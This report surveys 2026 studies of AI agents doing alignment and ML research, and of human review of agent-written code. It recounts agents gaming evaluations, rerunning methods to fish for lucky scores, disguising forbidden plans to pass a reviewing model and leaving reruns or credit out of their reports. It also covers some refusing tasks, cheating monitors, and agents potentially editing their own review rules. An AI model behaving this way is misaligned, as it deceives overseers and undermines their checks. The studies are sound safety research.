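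Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries. The write-up doesn't explain how the team noticed each hack or how many it might have missed. The team did keep the important logs outside the agents' workspaces and follow the experiments on a dashboard. None of the authors had predicted the hacks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on a second set of test questions, in which the maths questions came from a different source and the coding questions were harder. Researchers often use such tests to catch shortcuts.

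Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from ideas and experiments to evaluation. Someone has to find metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting. Anthropic adds that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That would work only if the evaluation could distinguish good methods from those that scored well through luck or cheating.

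### Ten alignment failures

In the August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put much more effort into the evaluation. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure and assigned each to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already introduced an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias through similar training.

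Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each researcher agent then chose a method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted the code. It could not change the paper after seeing the results, so it could not invent a rationale to fit them. One language model checked the code for rule violations, such as copying from a stronger model or using benchmark data. Another checked that the code matched the paper, which many AI-written papers have failed to do. If both approved, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, sent it to a separate evaluator and posted the result on a forum. A team continued this way for up to 48 hours.

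The evaluator used three to five benchmarks per failure. For each one, it calculated how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these shares, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>*n*</sub>, using their geometric mean:

(*c*<sub>1</sub> × *c*<sub>2</sub> × … × *c*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent had to improve every benchmark. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract labels the way the April agents had.

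| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own usual answer under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
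| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many attempts, usually 150 or more. The percentages are also hard to compare because the teams used different models and benchmarks.

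Using several benchmarks was important. When Chen and colleagues gave a team working on prompt injection only one benchmark, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap in one case and widened it by 11.9% in the other.

### Tests outside the search

The April methods had transferred unevenly, so Chen and colleagues tested for uneven transfer in several ways. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and each team's top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. They also repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held.

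The strictest test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents difficult situations for the model under test and another scores its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The team hadn't used Petri to choose any of these methods. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure. On prompt injection, for example, the best method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1.

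However, a method from the middle of the rankings had already lowered it to 2.5. On deception, the middle method did as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of these two failures and don't claim a general pattern, but the later hours of the search may have improved the benchmark scores more than the behaviour.

Some of the improvement also came with a loss of general capability. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but its tests were too small to detect moderate damage. All ten winning models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The winning method against reward hacking also lowered the maths score by 10 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version with a more cautious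 title, claims only in its abstract that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

Refusing more requests, including harmless ones, can also make a model look safer while making it less useful. Chen and colleagues ran two week-long searches on models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights, using Petri to score ten failures at once. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, but the team's rules disqualified it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed got 22.

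### Comparison with 28 researchers

To get a better human baseline than April's, the team paid 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. The team then wrote the code and ran the experiments.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved every benchmark.

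The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted at most seven ideas per failure and never saw a result or revised their ideas, while each team of agents learned from around 150 scored attempts. Researchers at a leading lab, with more time and better incentives, might also have done better than these participants. The result is good evidence that agents can search through methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour each in model fees compared with $150 for a person, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

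On deception, the best human and AI ideas were very similar. Both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives otherwise, using its own honest answers as examples. The agent's version also included pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, intended to teach the model to correct false statements without contradicting everything a user adds.

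Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, at least on jailbreaks, because within about 20 attempts they were exploring no more widely than the other teams. In the April study, different starting directions had helped a lot. The literature survey may have made them less necessary, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so the cause is unclear.

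Most of the agents' methods were versions of published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Cheating in the August study

After the runs, language models read the agents' records, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. One described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. Only one of the 39 attempts reached a team's top three, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

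This check is more systematic than any the April study describes, but the true rate of cheating could be higher than the 2.4% the monitor found. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so the same model did the research and judged it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

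### Training a stronger Claude model

The April method had failed to improve a production model, but the follow-up came closer. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which contained about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all its training, had closed 72%.

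Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the dataset addressed only ten failures, while production training has to cover many more. The team also chose the dataset by its Petri score and reported that same score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

The experiment is also a mild test of whether a weaker model can align a stronger one. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158.

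### Safety research without a score

Both studies dealt with problems where researchers can tell from a score whether a method worked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research can't be scored this way. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to find out whether it misbehaves, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about the model's behaviour in the real world. There are no clear criteria for these judgments, and people often get them wrong.

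Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are concerned about a plan in which each generation of agents produces the evidence that the next is safe. The plan could go wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers overlook.

Sound papers can also lead to a false conclusion when taken together. Suppose ten papers each find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is 20%. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

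Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train agents to evaluate research that has no clear score. Bowkis and colleagues point to a general difficulty with training on an easier task. Confirming that the skill has carried over to a harder task requires a reliable way to judge work on that task.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, places the bottleneck even earlier, in turning a vague concern into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. Africa, who graded one of the papers in the shadow evaluations, wrote in March 2026 that AI was unlikely to replace human judgment on these tasks within 18 months. The August study is consistent with that view, because people had already defined the ten failures and built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that new or very rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves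 agents without a score to improve.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could show how serious these problems are. One would give agents the notes and code from a finished research project, with results too recent for the model to have learned, and compare how well agents and people continue it. Another would have some agents hide errors in a collection of papers while other agents help people look for them.

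## InnovationEval and TasteVal: finding methods and choosing experiments

Most methods that Anthropic's alignment agents came up with were versions of published techniques. Two evaluations from October 2026 tested abilities that an agent would need to go beyond these, and their results seem at first to conflict. In InnovationEval, agents failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, but in TasteVal, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did.

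### The technique the agents had to match

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built InnovationEval around a single human discovery, a technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced SDPO. Epoch gave agents the problem that the paper had solved, without the solution, and measured how much of the paper's improvement they could achieve.

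SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning. In a typical case, a model writes programs and a computer tests them. The usual method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. Suppose one of eight attempts passes and scores 1, while the others score 0, so the average is 0.125. GRPO makes every token of the successful attempt more likely, in proportion to the 0.875 by which its score exceeds the average, and every token of the others slightly less likely. It doesn't identify which line of a failed program caused the failure, and if all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing.

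A failed program often comes with an explanation, such as an error message about a division by zero on line 73. SDPO shows this feedback to the same model and has it reread its attempt. At each position, the model calculates how likely it would now be to write each possible token. Training then follows the quantity

log [ *p*(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / *p*(token | question, earlier tokens) ]

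If a token had a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.1 after the feedback, the value is about −1.8, and training makes the token less likely. If the feedback makes no difference, the value is 0. In one example, a model with 8 billion weights wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback said to leave out *n*. When the model processed the function again with the feedback, it gave lower probabilities to only a few tokens, located where the mistake was.

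SDPO therefore uses the model as its own teacher and doesn't need a stronger one. It also adds little computing time, because the model rescores existing text instead of writing new text. On a set of programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

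### What the agents invented

Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had no internet access and a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The agents had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing method, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement. Owen and Bye report that, on a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and part of its score came from lucky reruns. Excluding the reruns and comparing the methods at similar running times reduced the figure to 15%. That would be about 1.1 percentage points on the programming problems in the original paper, where SDPO gained 7.6. Sol's improvement also seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable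 5's technique made no real improvement.

When they got stuck, both agents reran nearly identical training and kept the better results. This makes a useless method look good, because the best of many equivalent runs scores well partly by chance. The agents' records show that both knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its report, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol left them out of its report.

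Both reports also barely acknowledged the earlier work that the agents had drawn on, and described the new mechanisms in detail even though they did very little. An auditor who compared such a report with the results file might find that every number matched, but the reruns and the reasons for them appear only in the trace log. The agents in the shadow evaluations had mostly been more honest about failed experiments.

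### Trials with the answer available

By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models only had to identify that the technique applied and get it to work, rather than discover it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the word "SDPO", but it did not mention the technique or credit earlier work in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, although that change added little to its score. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

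Owen and Bye infer that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. The trials support this, because a lack of ideas can't explain a model's failure when it has read the solution. The trials also show that judgment during a project matters. Fable 5.1 had a good idea but dropped it because early results were poor, which is usually the right decision.

InnovationEval has so far used only one discovery, and Epoch AI picked it after it had succeeded. Many researchers were looking for better training methods in 2025, and most didn't find SDPO either. Nobody gave a human team the same problem and 3,000 GPU-hours, so the results can't show how far the agents were behind a typical group of researchers. They do show that these agents couldn't be relied on to make a discovery of this quality, or to admit when they hadn't made one. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better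 than models from a year earlier would have, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other papers.

### How TasteVal isolates judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and covers the last two. Each of its eight tasks has a fixed goal and a score. The tasks include selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist adversarial prompts.

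The team keeps the tasks secret so that future models can't learn them in training, but the paper describes one that went unused. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. All nine languages count equally in the score, but the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to decide whether that is better than giving Zulu a smaller share, how strictly to filter out spam and menus, and which experiment would settle these questions most efficiently.

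The model under test describes each experiment in words instead of writing code. A second agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results without interpreting them. Another model rejects descriptions that are so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of use on one graphics processor or 120 hours of elapsed time. The model under test sees its scores on validation data, but its final result comes from test data whose scores stay hidden. The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory lacked this protection when they chose among their experiments.

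Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, with the same coding agent and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Many had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and the team paid them to read up on their topic beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. The models' results are averages over six runs per task, so this part of the comparison favours the humans.

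### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. Suppose the expert takes the full 40 hours to reach a final score that the model reaches after 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. An expert who reached that score after 10 hours would give the model a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. In general, the multiplier is

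*M* = *C*<sub>expert</sub>(*s*) / *C*<sub>model</sub>(*s*)

where *s* is the lower of the two final scores and *C*(*s*) is the number of hours needed to reach it. The team combines runs and tasks using the geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average out to 1.

This comparison is uninformative when a model is far better or far worse than the experts. The team therefore compares the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and the oldest with GPT-4, then converts the results into expert units using models that fall in between. The second measure in the table does not account for computing time. On this measure, a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's final result scores 1.

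| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
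| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts' level. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone changes its multiplier only to 2.25. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary. The intervals are wide because the multipliers vary enormously between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

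According to that trend, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before then it doubled every 14 months. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 it rose about eightfold. The estimate hardly changed when the team varied the reference models or dropped the two newest ones.

Final results have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Both trends can be right, because the last improvements in a project take the most computing. If an expert's score rises steadily from 0.9 after 20 hours to 1.0 after 40, a model whose score is always 10% higher reaches 1.0 after about 22 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 1.8. A small lead in quality can therefore look like a large lead in efficiency. Neither figure is misleading for a lab with limited computing power, but "2.3 times as efficient"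 doesn't mean that the solutions were 2.3 times as good.

The multiplier also doesn't account for how much the model thinks. When the team made Opus 5 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first, it became 1.38 times as efficient on the six tasks in this comparison (95% confidence interval 0.86–2.18). It also began to predict numerical results and to state in advance when it would stop an experiment. The efficiency gain could be due to chance, but the multiplier also rose with each increase in the model's reasoning effort, which suggests that a lab can partly replace experiments with more reasoning by the model.

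### What the models still did badly

None of the 540 submissions that the team classified with a model contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published techniques, and some modified one. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% were combinations, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a technique. The model might miss a new idea or an obscure source, but people evidently didn't need to invent anything to do well on these tasks.

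Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 did repeat its training, but used the variation between runs to find a higher score.

The tasks also had a clear score, which researchers often lack. The team made harder versions of four tasks, in which the model had no validation data and didn't know how the evaluator would score its work. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts never tried the harder versions, and their results might have dropped too.

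TasteVal gives the coding to a separate agent, which could make the research easier. To test this, the team had Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and write the code on all eight tasks. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it got with the separate agent. Coding was therefore not much of an obstacle in these tasks, though they are small enough to run on one processor.

### Judging the next step

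Anthropic tested a narrower kind of judgment, choosing the next step in a session. In 129 comparisons, Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time. The comparisons came from sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic selected moments just before the researcher went wrong, so the model's success rate on ordinary decisions could be much lower.

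The judging may also have favoured the model. The judge, another Claude model, could see how the session ended, so it knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour. But nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. In TasteVal, by contrast, a bad choice uses up real computing time.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) also ran the experiments that models proposed, including the ones they ranked last. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. Model auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also non-obvious and beyond the original paper. The proposers' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but not demonstrably more often than the first experiment on the list would have. The models could produce worthwhile experiments,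 but there was little evidence that they could tell which to run first. TasteVal may be easier in this respect, because a model that starts with a poor experiment sees the result and has about twenty more chances.

### Why the results differ

The models tested explain part of the difference between the two October evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly in InnovationEval and scored 0.59 in TasteVal, below the experts. TasteVal has no result for Fable 5 because the model refused too many of the tasks. But Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored above the experts in TasteVal and still fell short of SDPO, even though they apparently knew about it, so newer models alone are unlikely to close the gap.

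The starting points differ more. In TasteVal, a deliberately weak solution scores 0, so a researcher who finds and combines good published techniques can get most of the way to the experts' result. In InnovationEval, a strong existing method scores 0, so an agent that only reproduces the best of what is already known gets no credit. The same skill at combining and tuning could therefore earn a high score in TasteVal and almost nothing in InnovationEval.

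The two evaluations also use very different human standards. The experts in TasteVal typically worked for 67 hours on a problem someone else had set. InnovationEval's standard was SDPO, a published success by eleven researchers, selected from everything the field had produced. Most of the 24 TasteVal experts would probably have failed InnovationEval too. The claim that Opus 5.5 can beat a good researcher in a week of experiments is therefore consistent with the claim that current agents can't yet match a good research group's best paper.

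The TasteVal result is more relevant to a lab when a project has a clear score and quick experiments, as much of the tuning in AI development does. InnovationEval is better evidence about whether agents could replace the researchers who invent new training methods. It also shows that somebody has to examine the logs, because the agents' reports were misleading when the agents had failed.

### From efficiency to forecasts

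Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their growth rate to the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might speed up its own development. This raised the model's estimated chance that improvements in research taste alone would make progress accelerate ever faster from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

The calculation assumes that TasteVal's growth rate carries over from experiments on one processor to the huge parallel experiments of a leading lab, and that models get better at picking problems as fast as they get better at designing experiments. TasteVal tests neither assumption. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, and note that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas instead of better tuning. They also say the trend could be too low, because they made little effort to get the best performance out of the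 models and labs may not yet be training models specifically for research taste.

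## Anthropic's code output and human review

AI labs already use agents on their own software, so their records show what happens when agents write most of a company's code. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report, gives figures for the company's codebase and concludes that human code review has become a bottleneck. In code review, an engineer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads and approves it before it is merged into the shared code. We can use the figures to roughly estimate how soon people will run out of time to read everything.

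### What the figures count

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably slightly low even for production code, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other programs.

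In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was four times as much output as without AI, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. An October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog gives a lower guess of less than double, even if AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

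Lines are a better measure of the burden on reviewers, who have to read a line to find out whether it has any value.

Output kept growing after the report. Anthropic merged an average of 2,500 changes per day in May and over 30,000 per day "as of September" (Anthropic, 2026). The second figure looks like a peak, because the company's chart, as described in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 changes per day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average. These figures are totals for the company's main code repository, and changes vary in length, so they don't show how much more each engineer would have to read.

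### When reading fills the day

The effect on review depends on how much time engineers used to spend on it. The starting shares in this table are invented, and the calculation assumes that people read every change at the same speed as in 2024.

| Share of an engineer's time spent reading changes in 2024 | With 8 times the code | With 16 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 80% |
| 6.25% | 50% | 100% |
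| 10% | 80% | 160% |
| 12.5% | 100% | 200% |

An engineer who spent 10% of the day reading changes in 2024 would now spend 80% of the day doing so. Anyone who started above 12.5% could no longer fit the reading into a day, and another doubling of code output would lower that limit to 6.25%. Hiring doesn't help if the new engineers also use agents and merge as much code as everyone else, because the amount of code grows as fast as the number of readers.

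Lines per engineer were flat through 2024, so the eightfold increase took about a year and a half, or about six months per doubling. At that average pace, the engineer now at 80% would reach the 100% limit in about two months.

Reviewers at the technology company Cisco found far fewer defects once they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting or went faster than about 500 lines an hour, according to a study of 2,500 reviews cited in Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review*. At 500 lines an hour, someone who did nothing else for eight hours would get through 4,000 lines, and even that is optimistic given the limit on a single sitting.

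Anthropic explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law. If review makes up 10% of the work and stays at its old speed while everything else becomes eight times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 4.7 times as fast (1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8)). The whole process can't become more than 10 times as fast, however fast the other work gets.

If an engineer spent 10% of their time on review in 2024, then to merge eight times as much code while still reading all of it at the old speed, they would have to do everything else 36 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because the engineers estimate their total gain at about four times. More likely, review took well under 10% of their time in 2024, or they now read less carefully or skip some of the code.

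*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed the output of developers on GitHub from written code to published releases, found a similar limit in practice. According to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), autonomous agents increased lines of code by 741% (to 8.4 times as much, close to Anthropic's figure), but releases rose only 20%.

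Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and at 0 neither can replace the other at all. As an illustration, take a standard economic model in which AI work *A* and human work *H* have equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

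If both start at 1 and *A* rises to 8, output rises by only 26%, and even making *A* infinite would add almost nothing further. Increasing human work, or reducing the need for it, would raise output much more. Anthropic and other companies have tried to reduce the human work in review by having AI review the code and having people read only some of it.

### Automated review

A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs.

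A reviewer that catches a third of bugs cannot make up for the growth in code by itself. If the number of bugs per line stays the same, eight times as much code has eight times as many bugs. The reviewer misses two thirds of them, so about 5.3 times as many bugs get through as before (8 × ⅔). To keep that number at its old level, the reviewer would have to catch 87.5% of bugs, or 94% if the amount of code doubled again. If it still caught only a third, bugs per line would have to fall by 81% to offset the eightfold growth in code.

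The calculation may be too pessimistic, because much of the extra code may be small tools that can't cause a serious incident. But it also assumes that human reviewers still catch as large a share of bugs as before, which they probably won't if they have to skim. The one-third figure comes from a test on code that Anthropic attributes to its engineers, and Claude may be better or worse at finding mistakes in its own code.

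On the team that develops Claude Code, several agents look for bugs in each change and others vote on what they find. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by a developer who writes as paddo (2026), points out that all of these agents run on Claude, so their mistakes are not independent and a bug that one reviewer overlooks may get past all of them. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem about alignment research.

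paddo's logs include 51 reviews in which a model from another company examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of these reviews, the second model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. One was a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out. The numbers are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. About a quarter of the second models' findings were also wrong. Still, a second model is a cheap addition, and these results suggest that it finds bugs that more votes from Claude would miss.

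Anthropic has given its automated code reviewer more authority over time. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published when Anthropic launched the tool for customers in March 2026, reported that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and said that approving a change was "still a human call". In November, Anthropic announced a test version of Claude Ship, a service in which agents can review, fix and approve changes. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, quotes the company's warning that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

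### Random samples

Instead of reading everything, people could read a random sample. If a share *q* of changes has a certain kind of flaw, the chance of finding at least one example in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of changes contain a flaw, a reviewer who checks 300 changes has about a 95% chance of finding at least one instance, assuming they always recognise it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance falls to 78%.

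Sampling is a good way to estimate how common a problem is. If careful checks of 300 changes find no instance of a flaw, it probably affects less than about 1% of changes. But sampling removes very few flaws. On a day with 30,000 changes, a flaw in 1% of them would affect 300, and a sample of 300 changes would include about three of those. The other 297 or so would merge unless something else caught them.

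A sample is even less useful for catching a single dangerous change, such as one that leaks customers' data. The chance that it is among the 300 is 1%. To have a 95% chance of including it, people would have to read 95% of all changes. Reading even the 300 would take 120 hours, at 200 lines per change and 500 lines an hour.

### Who sets the tiers

Reviewers can also concentrate on the riskiest changes. The Claude Code team used to have people review everything. Fung, who directs the team, says in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that it now wants human review where expertise matters, such as legal questions and security-sensitive code. Claude handles style, ordinary bugs and tests.

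*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a classifier that reads each change and decides whether it needs approval from no one, one person or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. According to paddo, these parts include billing and the program that automatically updates users' software, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the change's author.

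In the published examples, the company that writes the code also decides how much of it people must read. At Meta, each team can set its own risk policies for different folders of code, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026). This makes sense because the team knows its code best, but the team also has the most to gain from quick approval. An agent could also change the rules that decide whether a person reads its work. In *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a company describes guarding against this by treating the program that sorts changes by risk as high-risk itself, so someone other than the author has to approve any change to it.

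A classifier's mistakes are hard to notice because nobody reads the changes it wrongly labels safe. To check for them, a team could have people read a random sample of 300 changes that merged without human approval and count how many should have had it. An outside auditor could do the same without trusting the team's definition of risk.

### Agent-written code elsewhere

The largest study of code review inside companies found that people do read the extra code, and that it slows them down. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the study, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. Chen and Stratton used records of about 720,000 engineers to compare 655 firms before and after the firms adopted coding agents.

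| Measure | Change after adopting coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Woodruff had expected most teams to start approving changes without reading them, but takes these results as evidence that they read more carefully instead. In this view, the queue is long because reviewers are sending bad code back. The results could also be explained by much of the extra code being harmless but not very useful. The firms all used software that tracks engineers' work, so they may be better organised than most, and a count of bug reports can miss a rare but serious failure.

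Reviewers are also hard to replace, since 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. In the economists' model, software output grows 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current speed, but grows 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that the money at stake will push companies to approve changes faster without understanding them, which would look the same on a manager's dashboard as a real improvement.

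The evidence about human review on GitHub is less consistent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Among those with a recorded review, AI systems alone reviewed 59% and people alone reviewed 10%. Overall, a person helped review about 16% of the pull requests.

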